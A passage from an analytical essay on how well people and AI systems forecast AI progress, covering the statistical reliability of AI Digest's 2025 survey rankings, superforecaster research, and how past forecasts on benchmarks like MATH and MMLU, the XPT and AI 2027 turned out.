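Here *n* is the number of questions and *ρ* is the average correlation between a forecaster's luck on any two questions. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If luck on a single question has variance V, the average luck over *n* questions has variance V(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. This is V/n when there is no correlation, but with perfect correlation it stays at V however many questions there are.

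With a correlation of 0.3, eleven questions count as 11/4, or 2.75. Leaving out the cancelled persuasion question only lowers the figure to 2.70.

Adding more questions of the same kind would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent questions cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however many benchmarks are added. Organisers would learn much more about their entrants by repeating the contest in other years.

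The 0.3 is an assumption. The correlation between people's answers is not enough to establish it, because luck is shared only if the outcomes also miss the forecasts in the same direction. In 2025, revenue and Cybench came in well above the median forecasts, while SWE-bench Verified and public concern came in below. This suggests that the true correlation was lower than the similarity of people's answers implies.

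### From a place to an estimate of skill

A simple model treats each person's average score as the sum of their skill and their luck. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, start from the same model, which psychologists use for exams. The reliability of a contest, *r*, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in skill:

r = skill variance / (skill variance + noise variance per question / effective number)

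Suppose luck on a single question varies ten times as much as skill does. Then r = 1/(1 + 10/2.75), or about 0.22. Under these assumptions, skill accounts for about 22% of the variation in final scores and luck for the rest.

On a bell curve, third of 413 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. On average only a fraction *r* of anyone's lead comes from skill, so the best estimate of the part due to skill is 0.22 × 2.5, or about 0.54 standard deviations of the scores. But skill varies less than scores do. Its standard deviation is √r, or 0.46, times as large. Dividing 0.54 by 0.46 expresses the estimate in units of skill, and the whole calculation simplifies to:

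estimated skill = √r × 2.5 ≈ 1.2

Cotra's third place suggests she is about 1.2 standard deviations more skilled than the average entrant, which would make her roughly the 50th most skilled of the 413. The estimate is very uncertain, with an 80% interval from about 0 to 2.3 standard deviations, but there is about a 90% chance she is better than average.

| Forecaster | Place among 413 | Standard deviations above average score | Estimated skill |
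|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | 3rd | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Jonas Vollmer | 10th | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Peter Wildeford | 14th | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Thomas Larsen | 16th | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 41st | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The differences between the five are too small to be strong evidence of who is more skilled. Even Cotra's lead of 38 places over Kokotajlo implies only about a two-in-three chance that she is the better forecaster, if their luck was independent.

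The model also implies that most top finishers would place lower if the contest were repeated. If the same 413 people entered an equivalent contest, Cotra's expected score would be 0.54 standard deviations above average, enough for about 120th place. She would have a 22% chance of finishing in the top tenth again, compared with 10% for an entrant with no known record.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran another survey for 2026, which could test these figures. If enough people entered both surveys, the correlation between their scores in the two years would be a direct estimate of *r*. A correlation near 0.2 would support the assumptions used here, and one near 0.5 would mean they are too pessimistic. With 100 repeat entrants, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.1. Comparing scores on two halves of the 2025 questions would be a poorer test, because an entrant who guessed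 the year's general pace correctly would do well on both.

### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

The next table shows the estimate of skill for someone who came third, under different assumptions about luck.

| Correlation of luck between questions | Effective number of questions | Noise 3 times skill variance | Noise 10 times | Noise 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
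| 0.3 | 2.75 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The person who came third is probably among the most skilled 2% of entrants at one extreme, and probably near the 70th percentile at the other.

Research on geopolitical forecasting gives some idea of the noise ratio. Himmelstein and his co-authors studied 326 volunteers who forecast events such as elections and commodity prices in 2018. The average volunteer answered only about 14 of the 188 questions. The researchers divided the questions into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.36 to 0.40 between volunteers' accuracy on the two, depending on the accuracy measure. With about seven answers per person in each half, that implies a noise ratio of roughly 11 or 12.

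*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of ways to identify good forecasters, gives a second estimate. It describes an analysis of 515 people in an earlier tournament that randomly split each person's questions into halves of about 21. The correlation between halves was 0.75, which gives a noise ratio of about 7. Both calculations are rough because some people answered far more questions than others, but they make ten a reasonable starting point.

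The ratio for AI Digest's survey could well be higher. People in the geopolitical tournaments could revise their forecasts as news arrived, so those who kept checking gained an advantage on question after question, and that diligence counts as skill in these correlations. AI Digest scored its entrants on forecasts made by January 2025, which removes most of that advantage.

The bell curve is also a simplification, because the worst entrants scored much further from the middle than the best did. The people near the top were probably closer together than their ranks suggest.

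The calculation also treats Cotra as a random entrant, though she had been publishing AI forecasts for years. A reader who already had good reason to trust her should start with a higher estimate. But reputation alone is a poor reason. Atanasov and Himmelstein list two studies that compared people's forecasting error with a measure of how often other researchers cite them. One found no correlation, and the other found that error fell slightly as citations rose (a correlation of −0.15). In a study of political experts, the more famous ones tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33).

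A longer record would help more. If luck in different years is independent, raising the reliability to 0.5 would take four annual contests like AI Digest's, and raising it to 0.8 would take about fifteen.

### Evidence that skill persists

The best evidence that some people really are better forecasters comes from a tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams competed to predict geopolitical events, usually between a month and a year ahead. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. At the end of each season, it named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in elite teams.

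Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions on many subjects. If the questions had been independent, a noise ratio of ten would give a reliability of 0.91 for a forecaster who answered 100 of them. A correlation of only 0.02 between questions would lower that to 0.77. Both figures are far above the 0.22 for AI Digest's survey.

If the first season's winners had merely been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average in the next. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that it stayed high for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with about 2% expected by chance. Across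 all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65.

Talent alone does not easily explain both of those figures. If scores followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.65 between years, only about 27% of the top 2% would place there again. The project put its winners on elite teams, which probably explains much of the difference. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of these teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and question their teammates. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

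Other measurements found less persistence. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between forecasters' leaderboard ranks in successive seasons of the Good Judgment Project. Among traders in the project's prediction markets, who were ranked by earnings, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. A large profit from betting on events is therefore weaker evidence of skill than a good average score.

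Superforecasters also kept an advantage when they forecast further ahead. Kokotajlo reports that, over the four years, their forecasts 300 days before an event were more accurate than regular forecasters' at 100 days. The Hindustan Times, citing Mellers and colleagues, reports a larger gap, with superforecasters able to tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably at 300 days as regular forecasters could at 60. The two comparisons can give different numbers because telling events apart is only one part of accuracy.

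Some of this advantage came from effort. A contributor to the discussion *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* argues that many poor performers had stopped updating their forecasts, while the best kept checking the news. Some improved their scores by changing a forecast a couple of days before a question closed, when the event had already happened. Consistent with this, Atanasov and Himmelstein report that people who updated more often had smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), and that those who moved their forecasts in small steps did better than those who made large jumps.

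Diligent updating helps forecasters when news keeps arriving and the question closes within months, but it helps less when they must state, once, when AI research will be automated.

### Identifying good forecasters more quickly

Long tournaments are expensive, so researchers have looked for quicker and cheaper ways to identify skilled forecasters. Himmelstein and his co-authors found that tests of reasoning and numeracy helped to predict who would be accurate before any results were available. As results accumulated, past accuracy became the better predictor.

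*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a newer test that aims to identify skilled forecasters in one hour. The test combines reasoning tasks with a few carefully chosen real forecasting questions. The paper reports that the test explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy, and that the top 20% of test-takers forecast about as well as known superforecasters. Sensitivity to base rates, meaning how often similar events happen, predicted accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence.

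The test is less good at identifying the best forecasters. A third of the superforecasters who took it scored below the 75th percentile, so an organiser who kept only the top quarter would have excluded them. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* notes that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters. That could still help a contest with only eleven questions, where a few lucky answers can give a poor forecaster a high rank.

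Another shortcut is to measure how close a person's forecasts are to the crowd's, which can be done before anyone knows the answers. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe an experiment in which 175 people answered eleven forecasting questions, the same number as in AI Digest's survey, about politics, economics and public health. The researchers split the questions into sets of five and six in all 462 possible ways. On average, people's closeness to the consensus on one set correlated at about 0.44 with their accuracy on the other.

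This method assumes that the consensus has no systematic bias, though it is appealing for timeline forecasts because nobody can score them for years. In AI Digest's survey, the median revenue forecast was about half the true figure, so an entrant who had foreseen the growth would have looked like a poor forecaster until the results came in.

None of these findings about persistence or testing comes from questions about AI progress. The two large tournaments were geopolitical, and the one-hour test covers a wide variety of events. Good habits such as using base rates may well carry over, but forecasting AI also takes knowledge of which trends in the field are likely to continue. Epoch AI mentions a study in which superforecasters drastically underestimated how much AI could help non-experts with dangerous biology. AI Digest has published the results of only one annual survey on AI progress,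 so we can't yet tell from its leaderboard whether the same people do well twice.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with strong human forecasters. Organisers can measure a program's skill more precisely than a person's, because a program can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired or losing interest.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and others come from prediction platforms. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank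 above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction platforms.

"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data do not rule out equal accuracy. The institute tested whether each system was worse than the superforecasters. If they were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time for Cassi and 14% for Google DeepMind. Cassi's result is therefore close to a tie, but there is a fair chance that the superforecasters were still slightly better than Google DeepMind's system.

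Another weakness of the comparison is that the institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

Metaculus made a more direct comparison in the spring of 2026, when ten professional forecasters and a team of AI systems answered the same 99 questions. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.37-point win for the AI team to a 4.87-point win for the professionals. A year earlier, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every AI system.

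Even hundreds of questions did not produce a precise ranking. The larger contest between AI systems had 297 scored questions. The winner averaged 18.9 points, with a 95% interval from 15.2 to 22.6, while the tenth-place system averaged 13.9, with an interval that reached 18.6. Two systems that answered fewer questions had averages high enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st, because Metaculus ranks by total score.

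In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

That result is impressive, but the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best human forecasters, and its questions cover only about four months. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had already described AI successes in such tournaments as more like "exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. But the author thought that AI systems had come close to human performance.

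One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the site's history. Preseen did not make the top five in the September cup. The developer may well be highly skilled, but anyone with the sixth-best return among all of a site's customers has probably been lucky too.

Testing AI systems over several years is harder. Developers can give a system only information from before a certain date and ask it to predict events that have since happened, which would produce years of results in an afternoon. But the system may have learned the answers in training or may find them through a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims, based on this method, that AI systems match superforecasters, because many of the researchers who used it report such leaks.

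None of these contests provides a scored record on AI progress. ForecastBench has no category for it, and Metaculus included AI among its 17 subjects in the spring but did not publish separate AI scores. An AI system that forecasts when AI research will be automated therefore has less of a track record on AI progress than Cotra does, even if it is better at forecasting oil prices and elections.

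## How forecasts made several years ahead turned out

In three contests that began before AI Digest's survey, people forecast further ahead, in some cases to 2030 or beyond. In all three, they underestimated how quickly AI benchmark scores would rise. But they overestimated other things, such as how many AI papers researchers would write, so forecasters do not always predict too little change.

### Steinhardt's contest on four benchmarks

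In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. He asked what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks became standard tests of language models: MATH, a set of high-school competition problems that his own group had released, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The third tested video recognition, and the fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10, tested whether a model could still recognise pictures altered to fool it.

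Between 60 and 70 people entered. They gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their intervals as well as their medians.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

In his 2022 review, *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt reported that the results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best model had solved 6.9% of the MATH problems when the contest opened. The forecasters expected the score to pass 50% only in 2025, which Steinhardt had already thought was surprisingly fast, but Google's Minerva model passed 50% in 2022.

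Google published the Minerva result on the day the question closed. According to Steinhardt, it raised the best score from 7% to 50%, so if he had chosen 29 June as the closing date, the forecast would have been about six points too high. The later errors depended less on the exact closing date. By June 2023 the best score was 69.6%, against a 2021 forecast of 21%. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 model solved about 95% of the problems (McAleese, 2024, *Stephen McAleese's Shortform*), while the forecast for June 2025 had been 52%.

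The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was about $20 per question. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But other forecasts without these handicaps were not much better. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, to predict the MATH score in 2026 using software that allowed any distribution. Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

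Eli Lifland, who later refereed AI Digest's survey, also entered the Hypermind contest. On all four benchmarks, he expected slower progress than the other entrants did, and he later called his MATH forecast quite poor. He thought there was a 90% chance that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even if the platform had let him enter a wider distribution.

Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reported that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th. Metaculus's aggregate forecast did slightly better than his. Hypermind's July 2022 median forecast for MMLU was only 72.5%, and the result was again far outside the forecast distribution, although its forecasters had an extra month of information.

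Steinhardt had worked out his MATH forecast by listing the ways in which models might improve and estimating how many points each could add. He found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was about 18, which he later broke down as follows:

| Source of improvement | Estimated effect on the MATH score |
|---|---|
| A larger model (GPT-4) | +5 points |
| A better balance between model size and training data | +4 points |
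| More training data | +2 points |
| Training on the model's own step-by-step solutions | +8 points |
| Less training on mathematical text than Minerva had | −1 point |

He had foreseen most of these, but forgot that larger models are usually trained on more data and that a new model can be worse than the last in some respects. The breakdown is a guess, because OpenAI published few details of how it trained GPT-4. His results are encouraging, but two benchmarks in one year are too few to show that the method works.

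### Metaculus's AI progress tournament

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a broader set of forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. The 111 questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of new research papers and economic measures such as the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. He used Metaculus's aggregate forecast when each question closed, which was between four months and two years before the answer. Some of the other questions run to 2030, but we can learn little from the results so far about forecasts made more than two years ahead.

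Prieto looked at where each result fell in the forecast distribution. Over all 69 questions, he found no evidence that the forecasts were biased towards fast or slow progress.

That overall result combines errors in opposite directions. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, where nearly half of the 32 results fell in the top quarter of the forecast distribution. They overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They expected about 9,600 new preprints on natural language processing in the year from January 2021, but researchers posted about 8,100. They also slightly overestimated the economic measures, though this could easily have been due to chance.

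Some of the overestimates have little to do with AI. The largest error was on graphics cards, where forecasters expected about three times the performance per dollar that buyers got in January 2022. Prieto blamed shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners, which had pushed up prices. Other questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) makes a related criticism, that the tournament's questions were meant to give a general picture of the field rather than to inform a particular decision.

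Metaculus scored the forecasts with a version of the logarithmic score in which a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the permitted range gets 0. The average in this tournament was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts scored above 0. In an earlier, smaller series of AI questions, a group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on 11 numeric questions.

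The size of a score depends partly on how the organisers wrote the question, so the gap between 0.701 and 2.17 may not be as bad as it looks. If they allow answers from 0 to 1,000 when everyone knows the result will be between 40 and 60, even a mediocre forecaster will score far above 0. Prieto thought the AI questions might have been harder than usual or attracted less effort. He found no clear sign that forecasts made two years ahead were worse than those made less than a year ahead, and questions with more forecasters did not get better scores.

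### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, some superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions in four stages, and the institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute analysed the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

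The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
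| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put each below 50%.

Some of the superforecasters' trouble with MATH came from not knowing about recent progress. Steinhardt found that their first forecasts for 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%, although the Minerva model had reached 50% at about the time they were answering. He thought some of them might have run out of time, and that the experts might have done better only because they had heard about Minerva. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in later stages, but not by enough.

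Other relevant news was secret, so participants who hadn't heard it were partly guessing what a company had already achieved. One person who took part in both the XPT and Steinhardt's contest had learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before OpenAI published it, and so declined to answer the question about MMLU.

Over all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. Among the expert and superforecaster groups, the most accurate was 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

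The superforecasters did better than the experts on two questions about climate technology, where progress was slower than either group had expected. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts predicted $3.50, but the price was $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was 0.32 million tonnes a year, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

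The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with those of two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either formula. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and the formulas do well on those.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that the median beat the assumption of no change, but it did not beat the trend. A median removes errors that differ from person to person, such as one forecaster guessing too high and another too low. It can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes, which is why it did not fix the forecasts on MATH or the Olympiad.

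The participants also predicted some of the quantities in a model that Cotra had published in 2020 to estimate when AI might transform the economy. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives their median forecasts for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024, which were $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts. A more expensive run soon showed that the tournament's forecast was too low, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, but Cotra's forecast for 2025 was still much higher than estimates of actual spending at that time. Cotra and the participants were both wrong about how much computing a dollar would buy, though her forecast was certain to end up closer.

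This is modest evidence in Cotra's favour, because it concerns the inputs to her model. Someone can predict the price of computing well and still be wrong about how much computing a given kind of AI will need. The institute likewise found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about risks by 2100.

### Two studies of AI and biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's next large miss came in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong general forecasters. The main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. Participants also said how their answer would change if AI gained certain abilities, and when they expected AI to gain them.

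One of these abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The median expert thought this would raise the yearly risk of such an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030. By April 2025, only months after the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 could already match the best team.

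OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so AI may already have had the ability, unmeasured, while people were answering. If so, they underestimated what AI could already do. Someone who thinks AI is five years from an ability it already has will probably also expect later advances to take longer than they do.

The participants in this study underestimated how well AI would do on a test of knowledge, but forecasters overestimated how well a beginner with access to that AI could do the laboratory work. If Epoch AI was referring to this study when it wrote that superforecasters underestimated AI's help to non-experts, its description goes too far.

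Active Site, a non-profit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, such as growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the AI models available in the summer of 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

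| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With groups of about equal size, the actual percentages correspond to five people succeeding without AI and four with it, so the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI. But if the median forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded, so the forecasters were clearly too optimistic.

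The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The superforecasters did better mainly because they expected novices to struggle with or without AI. The two groups hardly differed on how much AI would help. The superforecasters expected it to raise the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and the virologists expected 10.

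These forecasts were about a trial already under way, so they are not evidence about predictions made several years ahead. They do show that forecasters in the same field can err in both directions within about a year, depending on whether the question is about a test or what people achieve with AI's help.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

One explanation is that forecasters ignored trends. This fits the MMLU results quite well. The best score rose from 49.8% in the summer of 2021 to 67.5% in June 2022. Adding the same gain again would have given 85.2% for June 2023, much closer to the actual 86.4% than the Hypermind forecast of 72.5%.

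The same calculation fails on MATH. It gives 93.7% for June 2023, which is 24 points too high, whereas assuming no change would have been 19 points too low. Researchers had only just released the benchmark in 2021, so there was hardly a trend to follow. On Metaculus, following a trend caused some of the overestimates. Prieto thought forecasters had expected too many papers on language processing because they assumed exponential growth would continue.

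The evidence is better that forecasters tend to expect no change. On several of Metaculus's image-recognition questions, they put almost all their probability near the existing record, and a new paper then beat it. Prieto noticed that as months passed without a new record, people became more confident that none would come, even when the trend over several years pointed to one. Many of these forecasts missed by only a point or two, but their intervals were so narrow that they scored poorly.

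Expecting little change is usually sensible, as the success of the no-change formula in the XPT shows. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in all six XPT comparisons above, four on AI and two on climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the experts' on climate technology but less accurate on AI. This pattern looks more like general caution than a specific misunderstanding of AI. Such caution probably helped them in geopolitical tournaments.

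New training methods explain much of the first surprise on MATH. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2022 review pointed out that when people made their forecasts, researchers had published results for only two models, neither of which used the newer technique of writing out reasoning step by step. Few people could have predicted exactly how Google would build Minerva.

But forecasters could have allowed for a jump without knowing the method. The same commenter gave the example of LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release, which is almost exactly what happened on MATH. One example chosen afterwards proves little, but forecasters could reasonably have decided how wide a range to forecast by checking how fast scores had risen on a dozen other new benchmarks.

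The misses are also less independent than they seem. Steinhardt's contest and the XPT both used MATH and MMLU. Metaculus's 32 benchmark questions covered only 13 benchmarks and indices, because many questions repeated the same measure for two or three dates.

If the four AI results in the XPT had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of roughly 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. If all four were consequences of a single surprise, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave to the least expected result. Correlation therefore makes their record much less damning, but doesn't excuse it completely, because 2.3% is still a low probability for something that happened.

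In a discussion of his *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland warned against drawing strong conclusions from MATH and MMLU. He pointed to an earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions, which had found weak evidence that forecasters expected *more* progress than occurred. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh the earlier finding. Since then, results on QuALITY, the Olympiad and the virology test have strengthened the case that people underestimate how well language models will do on difficult tests.

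The results have not strengthened the case for a general rule that forecasters underestimate AI progress. Forecasters expected too much progress on adversarial CIFAR-10, and on a few of Metaculus's benchmarks the best score barely moved. On WikiSQL, which tests whether a model can turn questions into database queries, the record stayed at 87.8% until 2023, when forecasters had expected 91.6%. Researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark. In Active Site's trial, someone who had raised their forecast to correct for past underestimates would have been even further off.

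Automated AI research partly resembles both kinds of question. Developers can train models to do well on coding and research benchmarks, where past forecasts have mostly been too low. But automating AI research also requires AI to do useful work inside a company with little or no human help, and none of these contests tested forecasts of that.

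## How forecasts made one year ahead turned out

One-year forecasts are a more recent test than the long-range contests. The results for 2025 are final, but those for 2026 are provisional until the year ends and referees rule on them.

### The survey's forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI compared the median forecasts in AI Digest's survey with the results. The last column gives the share of entrants' 80% intervals that contained the result.

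| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result | Intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
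| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The other four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings.

| Rating | Median probability of a rise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN), medium to high | 30% | Yes |
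| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | Cancelled |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the one for OSWorld was moderately low. The median for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, which was seven points too high. That error is bigger than it looks, because the forecast implied a gain of 16 points over o3 and the best model gained nine. The best model failed on 19% of the problems, compared with the 12% that entrants expected.

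Their reasons for expecting 88% were sensible. Companies were training models to do well on this benchmark, and scores usually rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI agreed with these arguments and could not explain why they failed. Flaws in the benchmark probably did not hold the best score down to 80.9%, because faulty problems probably make up only 5 to 10% of it, and the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

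The median forecasts on the three risk ratings that got an answer have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Most of that error came from the CBRN question. Many entrants thought models would struggle to devise new threats, but OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered meaningful help for people with only basic training. The question resolved "yes" based on OpenAI's judgment of its models, which does not show that they help beginners do better in a laboratory. The Active Site trial of mid-2025 models did not find such an improvement.

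On average across the seven numerical questions, 77% of the intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%. This suggests that the minority of entrants who gave intervals judged their uncertainty well, though seven outcomes is a small sample. Revenue was the only question on which nearly half of their intervals missed the result.

### Why Cybench and revenue were so far off

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that entrants wrote for their Cybench forecasts. Some entrants doubted that companies would publish high scores, and some argued only that the challenges looked hard, without extending the existing trend.

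The survey's outdated starting figure probably contributed to the error as well. The median entrant expected a gain of 27 points, from 35% to 62%. The US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%, and the same gain from there would have given a forecast of 72%, halving the error.

The revenue error splits in a similar way. The result was 1.9 times the median forecast. The true revenue at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, was 1.36 times the survey's figure. Revenue then grew by a factor of 4.75, while going from $4.7 billion to $16 billion would have required a factor of 3.4, so actual growth was 1.4 times what the median implied:

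1.36 × 1.40 ≈ 1.9

If entrants multiplied the number they were given, about half of the error came from that starting figure and half from growth. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to growth, because many entrants wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple each year. It also considered whether people had mistakenly forecast the year's total revenue instead of annualised revenue. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year, while the other 22 were too vague to tell.

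Cotra made the same kind of error on revenue. Her forecast of about $17 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.6-fold. The same growth from the better starting figure would have given $23 billion, which is about a quarter too low. On Planned Obsolescence, she graded her forecasts for OpenAI's ratings as fine and her forecast for public concern as somewhat high.

Her forecasts were too high on most benchmarks and too low on revenue. She noticed that this was the opposite of the usual complaint, which is that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. She felt she had made the usual mistake in earlier years, but she couldn't check because she had not written down clear predictions then.

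### How AI 2027 did in its first year

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, with dated predictions about benchmarks, revenue and computing power. Its follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), converts each quantitative prediction into a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so the pace was roughly a third.

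The group's headline result was 65%, but other ways of averaging give quite different results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66%. Treating all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group chose its method because it cares more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies have. The choice also made its own scenario look worse.

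The clearest miss was the forecast for SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Revenue was higher than predicted, with OpenAI reaching about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion.

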